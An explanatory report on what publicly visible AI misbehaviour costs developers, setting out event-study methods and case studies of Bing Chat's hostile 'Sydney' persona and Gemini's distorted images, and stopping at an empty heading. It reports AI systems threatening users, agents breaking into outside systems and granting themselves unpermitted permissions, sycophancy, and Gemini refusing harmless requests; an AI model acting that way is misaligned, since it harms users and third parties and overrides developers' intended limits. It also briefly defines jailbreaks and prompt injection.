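# What visible alignment failures cost AI companies

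## What is a visible alignment failure, and how can its cost be measured?

Alignment is the degree to which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does what its developer intends and what is acceptable to the people it affects. A visible alignment failure is unintended and objectionable behaviour by an AI system that becomes public and that observers trace to its developer. For example, Microsoft's search chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, Google's Gemini produced false historical images in 2024, and Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in 2025. In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into other organisations' systems while the agents' developers were testing them.

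Episodes like these can cost a developer money, and some very large loss figures circulate, especially for the fall in Alphabet's share price after the Gemini images. How informative such a figure is depends on the definition of failure, the costs included and the baseline used for comparison.

### Alignment failures and their neighbours

Developers shape a chatbot's behaviour through training rather than by writing out a set of rules. They train a large language model, a program that generates text, on a large amount of writing and then adjust it. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank the model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) notes in its review of the field that some researchers argue this may hide bad behaviour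 rather than remove it. A model can therefore pass every test its developer thought of and still misbehave in a conversation the tests didn't cover.

In November 2024 Gemini told a student to die, an incident cited in *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026). This was an alignment failure in the plain sense of the term. A factual error is different, because the software produces the kind of output the company wanted but gets the contents wrong. For example, Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, sued Google for at least $110 million over false statements in an AI-generated search summary, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. In deliberate misuse, the software does what its user wants, and the user intends the harm. The British engineering firm Arup lost £20 million this way after employees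 approved a transfer on a video call with AI-generated replicas of their colleagues, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. If an intruder uses a stolen password to copy an AI company's customer records, that is an ordinary security breach, because the model's behaviour plays no part.

Many real cases combine an alignment failure with misuse, a security breach or an error. A user who tricks a chatbot into giving forbidden instructions (a "jailbreak") is misusing it, but the developer also meant the model to refuse. An attacker can hide commands in a web page that an agent will read ("prompt injection"), and the attack then succeeds because the model obeyed the wrong person. When an agent under test gets into a stranger's server, the developer's alignment failure is also a security breach for the stranger. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes this kind of behaviour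 in the disclosures for its stock-market listing. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes the company on models "granting themselves permissions they had not been given" and on agents that follow their instructions in ways "contrary to the user’s actual intent". Error can also overlap with misalignment, as in sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. As a rough test, a mixed case belongs at least partly under alignment if the developer would have had to change the model's conduct to prevent the harm, rather than its knowledge or the company's passwords.

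### Where the record of failures comes from

Researchers mostly find their cases in public incident databases, which cover much more than alignment failures. Examples in the AI Incident Database include a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a trading algorithm that sets off a market crash, and contributors are told to submit an event when in doubt. One editor, Daniel Atherton, contributed 902 of its new incidents, while anonymous contributors, the next largest source, added 156. Allmendinger and colleagues merged this database with the AIAAIC Repository and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026.

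All three depend on press reports or other public sources, so they hold many cases from large, English-speaking companies and few from elsewhere. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone can report. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) describes a search of financial regulators' websites that found 20 trading errors by AI-driven systems, none of which appeared in any of four incident databases. Companies seldom report incidents themselves. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match with securities filings, the company involved reported 33.

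Incident counts are also hard to compare over time. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, distinguish three reasons a count can rise: people are readier to report incidents, they use AI more, or each use causes harm more often. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) adds that public attention to AI increases the number of reports while familiarity reduces it, and suggests that under-reporting is probably much the stronger effect.

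The average cost of recorded cases probably overstates what a typical misbehaviour costs a developer, because cases get into databases through press coverage, which is also how customers, investors and regulators hear of them. The average may still be a fair guide to the cost of misbehaviours that become visible.

### How a failure becomes a cost

The developer builds the model, and the deployer is the business or agency that puts it to use. One company can be both, as Google is when it runs its own model in its search engine. A failure can cost either of them money in several ways.

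| Cost | Developer | Deployer | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower market value | If it has listed shares or is raising money | If its own product carried the failure | Share prices, funding rounds |
| Lost customers and contracts | Subscribers, and deployers that switch to a rival's model | Its own customers | Usage figures, announced cancellations |
| Withdrawn or delayed products | Lost sales, repair, retraining | Interruption, the expense of changing supplier | Announcements; the lost sales are an estimate |
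| Lawsuits and fines | For the model, and for services it runs itself | For what the system told or did to its customers | Court and regulators' records |
| Dearer capital and insurance | Larger exposure than insurers will cover | Exclusions in ordinary business policies | Filings, policy terms |
| Staff departures | Mainly here | Rarely | Resignations, without a price |

Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. A fall in it reflects investors' estimate of what all the other costs will total, so adding the fall to the later fines counts the fines twice. Economists instead subtract fines, damages and repair costs from the fall. The remainder is the reputational penalty, the value a firm loses because others trade with it less or on worse terms.

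Either the developer or the deployer can be held liable. A court made Air Canada, as deployer, honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented. Wolf River is suing Google, the developer. According to aicentral, the complaint puts Wolf River's lost sales at $25 million in 2024, as customers who had seen the false claims cancelled their contracts. Wolf River is a third party, meaning someone harmed who is not a customer, supplier or investor of the firm, so Google bears the loss only if it settles or a court orders it to pay. Allmendinger and colleagues list maximum fines of 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited practices under the European Union's AI Act, 6% for very large platforms under the Union's rules for online services, and 10% of qualifying revenue from the British regulator Ofcom. These maximums are a poor guide to what a company should expect to pay.

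Product restrictions are common enough that Popchanovska and colleagues had to add a category for them when classifying responses to incidents described in 6,893 news articles. They started with an existing scheme built from published frameworks, but about 40% of the labels they assigned needed new categories, including restrictions on systems or features, legal enforcement, and financial or market controls.

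Insurance costs are harder to attribute to any one event. Anthropic has told investors that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", in a passage reproduced in National Law Review's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The reinsurer Munich Re offers cover for errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, while insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars or more. Companies that deploy AI also face limits in their ordinary policies. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* describes standard wording, in force since January 2026, that lets insurers exclude injury, damage or defamation arising from generative AI. Bloomberg Law cites a count of 2,369 such exclusions filed across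 49 American states by the middle of the year. Insurers apply these terms to careful and careless companies alike. This is a form of shared industry reputation, in which the public and regulators (and here insurers) tend to judge a whole industry by one firm's failure, so part of the cost of a failure falls on the developer's competitors.

### The event study

The standard way to measure an event's financial effect on a listed company is an event study, which compares the actual return on the company's shares with the return expected had the event not happened. A return is the percentage change in the value of a holding over a day. *Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay, 1997) sets out the usual procedure.

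The analyst begins by identifying the event date, the day investors first learn the news. Ekkayokkaya (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, urges great care over this date and advises keeping the window of days around it as short as possible. The window normally includes the following day, because news may break after trading closes. For a chatbot failure, the date is often debatable because a user's screenshot, the first newspaper story and the company's apology may be days apart.

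Next comes the benchmark. Over an earlier stretch of trading, commonly 120 or 250 days and excluding the event itself, the analyst fits a straight line relating the share's daily return to that of a broad index such as the S&P 500. This is the market model:

expected return = α + β × market return

Here β measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and α is its average daily drift when the market stands still. The part of the event-day return that the line does not explain is the abnormal return:

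abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Adding up the abnormal returns for each day in the window gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR. To judge whether it is unusual, the analyst divides it by the share's normal unexplained variation over the same number of days:

test statistic = CAR ÷ (σ × √number of days)

where σ is the standard deviation of the daily gaps between the share's return and the fitted line. By convention, a result beyond about 1.96 in either direction counts as statistically significant, since chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Multiplying the CAR by the company's market value just before the window turns it into dollars.

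Suppose a hypothetical company is worth $1 trillion, with α at zero and β at 1.2. On the day its chatbot fails publicly, its shares fall 4% and the market falls 1%. News reports would put the loss at $40 billion. But the market model predicts a 1.2% fall in the shares from the market's decline alone, so the abnormal return is −2.8%, a loss of $28 billion.

### One share, one event

Even the $28 billion figure is shaky because it rests on one event, and MacKinlay says that tests on one observation "are not likely to be useful". He studied 600 earnings announcements by the 30 companies in the Dow Jones index, 238 of them bad news. On the day of a bad announcement, the average abnormal return was −0.68%, with a standard error of 0.098%. The resulting test statistic of −6.93 leaves no real doubt that the drop was more than chance, but only because the average covers so many announcements. His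 figures imply that the normal variation for a single announcement was about 1.5%, so one announcement with the average drop would have had a test statistic of roughly −0.45, too small to distinguish from an ordinary day.

With the same 1.5% daily standard deviation, the invented company's fall has a test statistic of −1.87, just short of the conventional threshold for significance. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about $57 billion to a gain of about $1 billion. Lengthening the window to catch a slow reaction makes an effect harder to detect, because noise accumulates. Over five days, the share price would need an abnormal fall of about 6.6% to be statistically significant.

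Weak tests also overstate the losses they detect. If the true effect of a failure is −1.5%, an analyst facing that much noise would detect it about one time in six, and only on days when chance had pushed the measured fall to 2.9% or more, nearly double the true figure. Brav and Heaton, in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation*, find a sizeable upward bias of this kind in the damages that experts calculate for court cases. People remember and quote the cases with dramatic falls, so the bias very likely affects the popular loss figures for AI failures as well.

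*Valid Inference in Single-Firm, Single-Event Studies* shows that the standard test too often raises false alarms and misses real effects when applied to one firm and one event. It proposes ranking the event day's unexplained return against the share's own earlier ones. With 250 earlier days, a fall would have to be worse than all but about a dozen to be significant at the 5% level. This method corrects for returns that are not normally distributed, but it does not show what caused the fall.

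To attribute a change in share price to an alignment failure, the analyst has to rule out other news, and AI companies produce a lot of it. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) reports that in the days after a leading developer releases a model, the shares most sensitive to AI beat the least sensitive by 1.7%, or 0.9% after further adjustment. A rival's launch in the same week as a chatbot scandal could therefore move the company's share price in a way that subtracting the broad market's return does not remove. Using an index of technology shares instead would help, but if the scandal leads investors to mark down the whole sector, subtracting the sector's fall hides part of the effect. Averaging over many failures at many firms deals with noise and coincidence far better. The researchers whom *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* credits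 with inventing the method intended it for several firms, several events, or both.

### Companies without a share price

Much of the record concerns companies to which none of this applies. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in Allmendinger and colleagues' securities data except Alphabet, but they had to leave OpenAI out because it files no such reports. Anthropic also had no listed shares when its agents caused trouble in summer 2026.

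The remaining indicators are rougher. A funding round puts a value on a private company, but rounds come months apart, and each price reflects everything that happened in between. Companies publish their run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, more often. However, they choose when to publish it, and it is not the same as revenue booked in a year. A cancelled contract is good evidence when the customer gives the failure as its reason, though customers have little cause to do so in public. Measuring a company's share of all chatbot use removes the effect of overall market growth, but misses any damage that spreads equally to its rivals.

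Most of these indicators have been rising steeply, but they might have risen further without the failures. The cost of a failure is the difference between what the company achieved and what it would have achieved otherwise, and only the first can be observed. Suppose a company's revenue run rate triples from $10 billion to $30 billion in the year after a scandal. The scandal cost $3 billion of annual revenue if the run rate would otherwise have reached $33 billion, and nothing if it would have reached $30 billion anyway.

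An analyst can try to estimate the missing figure from the company's earlier trend, from rivals that had no scandal, or from countries and products that the failure did not affect. Each substitute can mislead, because the trend might have changed anyway, rivals launch their own products, and news of the failure can spread to other countries. Growth also makes visible failures more likely. A chatbot with ten times as many users has far more conversations that can go wrong and far more people ready to post the result, so the fastest-growing developers would tend to have the most scandals even if every scandal drove customers away.

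## What did Bing Chat's hostile persona cost Microsoft?

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Ten days later it limited conversations to five exchanges because the chatbot had threatened and insulted users. The damage that outsiders can measure was small. Microsoft's shares did slightly worse than the market, but chance could easily explain the difference, and the company relaxed the limits within weeks. It is harder to say whether the chatbot's behavior kept Bing from winning users from Google.

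### Ten days in February

Microsoft (2023) announced the new Bing on 7 February and gradually let people in from a waiting list. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, developed the underlying model. Microsoft, which had already invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, helped build the chatbot and deployed it under its own name.

Hostile replies began to circulate early the following week. According to Fortune (2023), the chatbot insisted to testers that the year was 2022 and told them to change their attitude when they tried to correct it. The programmer Simon Willison collected the strangest examples on a page whose title quotes one reply, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

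On 16 February the New York Times published Kevin Roose's column *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (Roose, 2023), about a two-hour conversation with the chatbot. The chatbot called itself Sydney, the code name developers had used while building it, and wrote that it wanted to escape the search engine. It also declared its love for Roose and claimed that he was not happily married. Roose described himself as fascinated and impressed as well as frightened. A week later, Fortune reported that Sydney had rattled users before the launch, so Microsoft probably had some warning.

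Microsoft imposed its limits on 17 February, the day after the column appeared. The next day, Mollman (2023) wrote in Fortune that Microsoft and OpenAI were racing to reassure the public.

### Why the chatbot turned hostile

Microsoft explained the behaviour in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, a post that Search Engine Roundtable (2023) was covering by 16 February. Microsoft found that conversations of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies outside its "designed tone". It believed that long conversations confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

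Both causes fit how language models work. A model writes each reply by continuing all the text before it, including the conversation so far. As a strange conversation grows, the developer's instructions make up a smaller share of that text, and another strange reply becomes more likely. This explanation of Bing Chat's behavior is an inference from how models work in general. McGregor (2023) reached a similar view in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv* by reading Roose's transcript as improvised theatre.

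gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a tagging system that Microsoft later added to help the model distinguish the user's words from search results and from its own earlier replies. If the model had been mixing these up, it could have treated its own odd remarks as something the user wanted more of. This might help explain the threats, but the fix doesn't prove that the confusion caused them.

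Conversation length explains Roose's two-hour chat better than it explains the quarrel about the year, where the user was only correcting a date. Microsoft's first limit was five exchanges, a third of the length at which it had reported trouble. It may have doubted that conversations below that length were safe, or it may have wanted a wide margin.

### Microsoft's shares against the market

Microsoft's shares were already moving on AI news before anything went wrong with Bing Chat. On 8 February they rose as much as 3.4% to $276.76, taking the company's value above $2 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejoins Apple in $2 Trillion Club as Rally Accelerates* (2023). That implies a close of about $267.70 on launch day, the day before. Any fall measured from that price partly reflects fading enthusiasm about the launch.

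The wider market also fell on the day of Roose's column. Wholesale prices had risen faster than economists expected, and investors feared higher interest rates, according to the Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 2/16/2023* (2023). Sharecast's *US close* records falls of 1.38% in the S&P 500 and 1.78% in the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies. A $2 trillion company that moved with the Nasdaq would have lost about $36 billion that day even without a scandal.

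The first hostile replies, the column and the limits all came between the market close on 7 February and the close on 17 February. By 17 February, Microsoft's shares were up 7.6% for the year, according to *2023 YTD Percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks* (2023). That puts the share price at about $258, roughly 3.6% lower than on launch day. The S&P 500 fell about 2.1% over the same eight trading days, based on the daily values in Options Analysis Suite's *SPX Options History* (2023). If Microsoft's shares normally moved one for one with the index, the cumulative abnormal return was about −1.5%, or $30 billion in lost market value.

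That $30 billion estimate is weak. If Microsoft's unexplained variation was only 1% a day, which is probably too low and so makes the estimate look more precise than it is, the standard deviation over eight days would be about 2.8%. The test statistic would then be near −0.5, and the 95% confidence interval would run from a loss of about $140 billion to a gain of about $80 billion. The window also contains other bad news about the same product. On 15 February, Gordon (2023) reported in *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* that Bing's launch demonstration had contained wrong financial figures, a week after an error in Google's demonstration of its Bard chatbot had wiped billions from Alphabet's value.

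If investors needed time to absorb the story, the damage should have appeared in the following week. Microsoft's value did drop from $1.93 trillion to $1.86 trillion, and someone could present that $70 billion as the price of Sydney. However, the year-to-date figures in that table and its successor, *2023 Percentage Returns of 5 Largest U.S. Stocks* (2023), imply that the other large technology companies did worse:

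| Company or index | Change, 17 to 24 February 2023 |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | −3.4% |
| Apple | −3.8% |
| Amazon | −3.8% |
| Alphabet | −5.5% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.3% |
| S&P 500 | −2.6% |

Microsoft's stock return was about a tenth of a percentage point lower than the Nasdaq's movement would predict. That difference, worth roughly $2 billion, is far too small to distinguish from zero.

By the start of March, Microsoft's shares had lost their gain from around the launch and were back at about $247, where they had ended January. Bloomberg's *Microsoft and Alphabet Fail to Show at the AI Party* (2023) attributed both companies' weak performance that year to slow returns on AI investment and rising interest rates. Microsoft's shares then rose about 17% during March, based on prices in Options Analysis Suite's *MSFT Options History* (2023), and passed their 2021 record on 15 June, according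 to TechCentral's *Microsoft shares hit record high* (2023). The recovery rules out a large, lasting loss of confidence in Microsoft, though it doesn't prove that Sydney cost the company nothing.

### The limits on conversation

The clearest harm was to the product, because Microsoft limited how many turns (a question and its reply) users could have. OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023) dates the first limits to 17 February. Microsoft then relaxed them in steps, as reported at the time in Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023), Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023).

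| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| Within a week | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

By the end of March, users could again hold conversations longer than 15 questions, the point at which Microsoft had reported trouble. Long conversations had been unavailable for about six weeks.

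Few users probably noticed the limits on chat length. Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that the vast majority found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. But Microsoft was defending the limits, and its figures don't measure how much users valued their conversations. The few people who talked to Bing for an hour may have been its keenest users. Windows Central describes a social media backlash against the limits, and Microsoft acknowledged that many users wanted longer chats back. Some had come to Bing for the kind of chat the limits restricted. In its first-week post, Microsoft had listed "social entertainment" as a use it hadn't fully foreseen.

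The preview was free, so customers had little to cancel, and no partner or large customer is known to have left over Sydney. OpenAI stayed, and in May Microsoft (2023) described further joint work with it.

Two earlier chatbots fared much worse. In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, which talked to people on Twitter and learned from their messages. Users got it to post racist and antisemitic remarks, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day, apologised and never relaunched it. In November 2022 Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model built to help with scientific writing. Scientists showed that it produced convincing but false papers and references, so the failure was mostly error rather than misalignment. Meta took the demo down after three days, less than two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but kept the model available to researchers.

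With Tay and Galactica, the companies lost the product itself. Neither product had revenue to lose, so the loss was the development work and whatever the products might have become, and nobody can reliably estimate the value of the latter. Microsoft had much stronger reasons to repair Bing Chat than to withdraw it. The chatbot was central to its challenge to Google, and 71% of early users' ratings of Bing's AI-written answers were positive. The fault also appeared mainly in a kind of conversation that Microsoft could cut short while keeping the rest of the service.

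### Daily users and search share

On 8 March, three weeks after Roose's column, Microsoft announced that Bing had passed 100 million daily users. That figure can't show whether usage changed, because Microsoft had published no daily count before the chatbot arrived, as *Microsoft bing 100 million daily active users milestone* points out. Even so, it is the figure people most often use to argue that the scandal did no harm. In *The New Bing and Edge – Progress from First Month*, Microsoft credited the milestone to years of steady progress, with "a little bit of a boost" from more than a million new preview users.

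The total also consists mostly of people who weren't using the chatbot. In May Microsoft reported half a billion chats since the launch, or fewer than six million a day, while Bing had over 100 million daily users. Microsoft again gave that daily total only as "over 100 million", so it's impossible to tell from the two announcements whether the number grew in between. Installations of the Bing app had quadrupled, but that doesn't show how many people kept using it.

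Search share is a better measure because it compares Bing with its main rival. Microsoft claimed in May that Bing's share had grown, but gave no figure for how much of the growth came from chat. *AI-powered chat helps Bing make a small dent in Google's search hegemony* (2023) cites estimates by the web-traffic firm StatCounter that put Bing at 6% or 7% of searches in the United States in March, with Google typically just under 90%. Microsoft still called itself a "small, low, single digit share player". StatCounter bases its estimates on the visits that search engines send to other websites, so they exclude questions that Bing answers in the chat without a click. They could therefore understate both the chatbot's success and the harm if users gave up on it.

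### Free publicity or a lost opening?

Sydney made Bing famous, so the scandal could be seen as free advertising for Microsoft. Willison (2023), in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, reported that his page of strange replies had drawn more than a million visitors by 24 February, and the New York Times had put Roose's conversation on its front page. About a third of preview users were new to Bing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's Bing reaches 100 million daily active users* (2023).

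The timing weakens the claim. Neowin's *71% users upvoted AI-powered responses by the new Bing* describes demand in the "multiple millions", a long waiting list and a surge in app-store rankings, all in the first week, mostly before the column. Because more people were waiting than Microsoft would let in, extra publicity could lengthen the waiting list without adding any users that month. The possible gain was also small. If the preview had three million users and Sydney's notoriety had attracted all those who were new to Bing, they would have made up about 1% of Bing's daily users.

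The opposite view is that Microsoft wasted a rare chance to take users from Google. For a few weeks it had a feature that Google had not yet released to the public, and longtime Google users were willing to try something else. One of them, Roose, wrote in the week of the launch that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine, then changed his mind a week later. Gaining one percentage point of American searches would have raised Bing's use there by about 15%, so even a small number of people like Roose could have mattered more than any visible change in the share price.

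But one columnist's change of mind is weak evidence about millions of searchers, and Roose had seen behavior that most users never saw. The complaints that Microsoft acknowledged were about the limits, which suggests that many active users wanted more of the chatbot, although people put off by Sydney were unlikely to stay and complain. Even a polite Bing would have had to overcome people's habit of using Google and Google's position as the default on most phones and browsers. Microsoft probably lost some searchers because of Sydney and the limits that followed, but the published figures are too coarse to show a loss of even half a percentage point.

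## Did Gemini's images cost Alphabet $90 billion?

In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini drew Vikings and Nazi soldiers as people of colour, and Google stopped it from drawing people. Within a week Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost more than $90 billion in market value. Most of that loss came on a single day, when the wider market's movement left about $73 billion of it unexplained. This unexplained loss was probably too large to be chance, but its true size is very uncertain. The shares recovered within a month. Analysts at the time worried less about the pictures than about Google losing its search business to a competitor with better AI.

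### What Gemini drew, and why

Gemini began making images of people at the start of February, with Google's Imagen 2 model. On 21 February social media users began posting Gemini images that showed America's Founding Fathers as people of colour (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). Gemini also put women and people of colour into images of Vikings, Nazis and the Pope, and sometimes declined to depict white people (Semafor, 2024, *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'*). Google announced on the morning of 22 February that it was pausing images of people.

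A day later, Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because users around the world who ask for a picture of football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. According to Semafor, other companies' image generators had been criticized for showing professionals as mostly white. But Google's tuning made no exception for requests that should not produce a range, such as a historical scene or "a white veterinarian with a dog". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests it wrongly treated as sensitive.

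The first fault accounts for the Vikings, and the second probably accounts for many of the refusals to draw white people. Raghavan also reminded readers that language models hallucinate, meaning they sometimes state falsehoods, but neither of his two causes is a hallucination. The model almost certainly had enough information to draw a white Founding Father, but the tuning pushed it away from doing so. That makes the episode an alignment failure, though many reports described it as a failure of historical accuracy.

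The row soon spread from Gemini's pictures to its text, after users found answers that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Hitler's. On the evening of 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told staff in a memo that the responses had offended users and shown bias. He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, a better launch process and more testing.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the day before that Google aimed to restore the feature in the "next couple of weeks", but it took six months. On 28 August (SiliconANGLE, 2024), Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return over the coming days, at first only for paying users working in English. The new version used a newer model, Imagen 3, and would not make photorealistic pictures of identifiable individuals or any pictures of children.

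This delay is the best-documented harm the episode did to Google, and it lasted much longer than the six weeks during which Microsoft prevented long conversations with Bing Chat. Nobody has reliably estimated how much money the delay cost Google. Gemini's other functions stayed available, and Google may have spent part of the time waiting for Imagen 3 rather than repairing the old feature.

### Where the different loss figures come from

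Press reports put Alphabet's loss at from about $70 billion to $96.9 billion. The estimates covered different periods, and some were rougher than others.

Alphabet has two classes of listed shares, A and C. On Monday 26 February, Class A closed at $137.57, down 4.4%, according to MarketBeat's *Alphabet (GOOGL) Stock Chart & Stock Price History* (2024). Class C closed at $138.75, down 4.5%, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Google's Image Generation AI's Absurd Response "Nazi Army = Asian Race"*. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2024) lists 5,874 million Class A shares and 5,617 million Class C shares in April, along with 867 million Class B shares, which don't trade. If Class B shares are worth as much as Class A, Alphabet lost about $80 billion in market value that day, with about $43 billion from Classes A and B and $37 billion from Class C.

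That matches the one-day loss of $80 billion in Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Faces 'Clear and Present Danger' of Falling Short in AI* (2024). Bloomberg's *Alphabet drops during renewed fears about Google's AI offerings*, published while the market was still open, gives a lower figure of "more than $70 billion". The Asia Business Daily gives about $70 billion for the whole day, which is too low for the closing price it quotes.

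The highest figure, $96 billion, covers more than one day. Fox Business' *Google loses $96B in value on Gemini fallout* reports a fall from $1.798 trillion to $1.702 trillion, or 5.4%, since the pause. That percentage fits the closing prices of Thursday 22 February and Wednesday 28 February. The Edge Singapore later wrote that Alphabet had lost over $90 billion on one trading day in February. Alphabet had no one-day fall that large that month, so the figure may be a loss over several days, mistakenly reported as a one-day loss.

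### The abnormal return

All these figures are raw changes in value, whereas an event study would first subtract the market's movement. The S&P 500 fell 0.4% on 26 February, according to Quartz's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/26/2024* (2024). The calculation also requires three assumptions: Alphabet's shares normally move one for one with the index (β = 1), have no drift of their own (α = 0), and have an unexplained variation of 1.5% a day. Averaged over all its shares, Alphabet fell 4.5% from a value of about $1.79 trillion.

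abnormal return = −4.5% − (1 × −0.4%) = −4.1%

lost value = 4.1% × $1.79 trillion ≈ $73 billion

test statistic = −4.1% ÷ 1.5% ≈ −2.7

The choice of benchmark hardly matters, since using a β of 1.2, or the Nasdaq Composite instead of the S&P 500, gives an estimated loss between $72 billion and $78 billion. Sampling noise matters far more, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about $21 billion to $126 billion.

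The test statistic is beyond the usual threshold of 1.96, but it depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 1.5%. As a rough check, MarketBeat's prices give a standard deviation of 2.1% for Class A's daily returns over the 20 trading days up to 21 February. Most of that came from 31 January, when the shares fell 7.5%, three weeks before the complaints about Gemini began. Without that day, the standard deviation is 1.2%. The test statistic is therefore about −1.9 if days like 31 January are normal for Alphabet's shares, and about −3.3 if they aren't.

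Another problem is that people chose Monday as the event date because the shares fell that day. Complaints had spread the previous Wednesday, when Class A shares rose 1.0%. Google paused the feature on Thursday, when they rose 1.1%, and Raghavan apologized on Friday, when they barely moved. Choosing the worst of four trading days after the fact roughly quadruples the chance of a false alarm, in this case from about 0.6% to 2.5%. Monday still looks unusual after that correction. Investors may have reacted late because the row had grown over the weekend, or because analysts began to write about what it meant for search.

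Longer windows give less certain results. The table below uses Class A prices and the same assumptions, except for the second row, which uses the percentages from Fox Business. The S&P 500 levels come from Quartz's reports for 21 February, 4 March and 27 March and from Zacks' *Stock Market News for Feb 29, 2024* (2024). Rounding causes some small mismatches.

| Closing prices compared | Trading days | Alphabet | S&P 500 | Abnormal return | Test statistic |
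|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 26 February | 1 | −4.4% | −0.4% | −4.1% | −2.7 |
| 22 to 28 February | 4 | −5.4% | −0.3% | −5.1% | −1.7 |
| 21 to 28 February | 5 | −4.3% | +1.8% | −6.1% | −1.8 |
| 21 February to 4 March | 8 | −6.5% | +3.0% | −9.4% | −2.2 |
| 21 February to 27 March | 25 | +5.8% | +5.4% | +0.5% | +0.1 |

The $96.9 billion figure comes from the second row. Subtracting the market's fall only reduces it to about $92 billion. But the noise is twice as large over four days as over one, and the confidence interval runs from a loss of $197 billion to a gain of $14 billion.

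Fox Business' comparison also begins at Thursday's close, hours after Google announced the pause. An event study would normally start from Wednesday's close. That shrinks the raw fall to 4.3%, because the shares rose on Thursday, but increases the abnormal loss to roughly $108 billion, because the S&P 500 rose 2.1% over Thursday and Friday and Alphabet rose by less than half as much. Alphabet may have lagged because of Gemini, or because other companies had better news that week.

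By 4 March the abnormal loss had reached about $167 billion and was again statistically significant. Attributing this loss to Gemini's images assumes that investors were still absorbing the news a week and a half after the pause, and that nothing else moved Alphabet's shares in the meantime. By 27 March the abnormal loss had disappeared.

### The recovery

Class A shares reached their lowest close on 6 March, at $131.40, 8.7% below their price before the Monday fall. On 18 March they rose 4.6% to $147.68, passing that earlier price for the first time. They ended the year at $189.30, up 37% for the year, according to Convex Trade's *Alphabet (GOOGL) in 2024*. On 26 February 2025, exactly a year after the fall, they closed at $172.73, according to StatMuse's *googl stock price average for febuary 2025* (2025). That was 20% higher than before the fall, but the size of the gain depends on the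 date chosen. The shares lost 15.2% during February 2025, and four weeks earlier the gain would have been about twice as large. By March 2026 Alphabet was worth $3.66 trillion, about double its value before the images, according to *Alphabet Inc Class A (GOOGL)* (2026).

Alphabet's later share price doesn't show whether the images did lasting damage, because other news also moved it. On 25 April 2024, the Class C shares rose 12% in after-hours trading after the company announced strong quarterly results and its first dividend, as YCharts' *Alphabet Inc (GOOG)* (2024) shows. Those results would have lifted the price with or without the Gemini episode. The shares ended 2024 at $189, but if the images had permanently removed 4.1% of Alphabet's value, they would have ended the year at about $197 without them.

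Statistics can't settle the matter either. Over 25 trading days, ordinary variation gives a confidence interval of about 15 percentage points, or some $260 billion, on each side of the estimate, so a lasting loss of $90 billion could easily go undetected.

The quick rebound fits the idea that investors overreacted by selling on fears about Google's future, then changed their minds when users did not leave. If so, the loss fell mostly on people who sold in late February and early March. Alphabet would have lost little, since a company does not pay out cash when its share price falls. It was also using a record part of its cash to buy back its own shares, which the lower price made cheaper.

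### What investors feared

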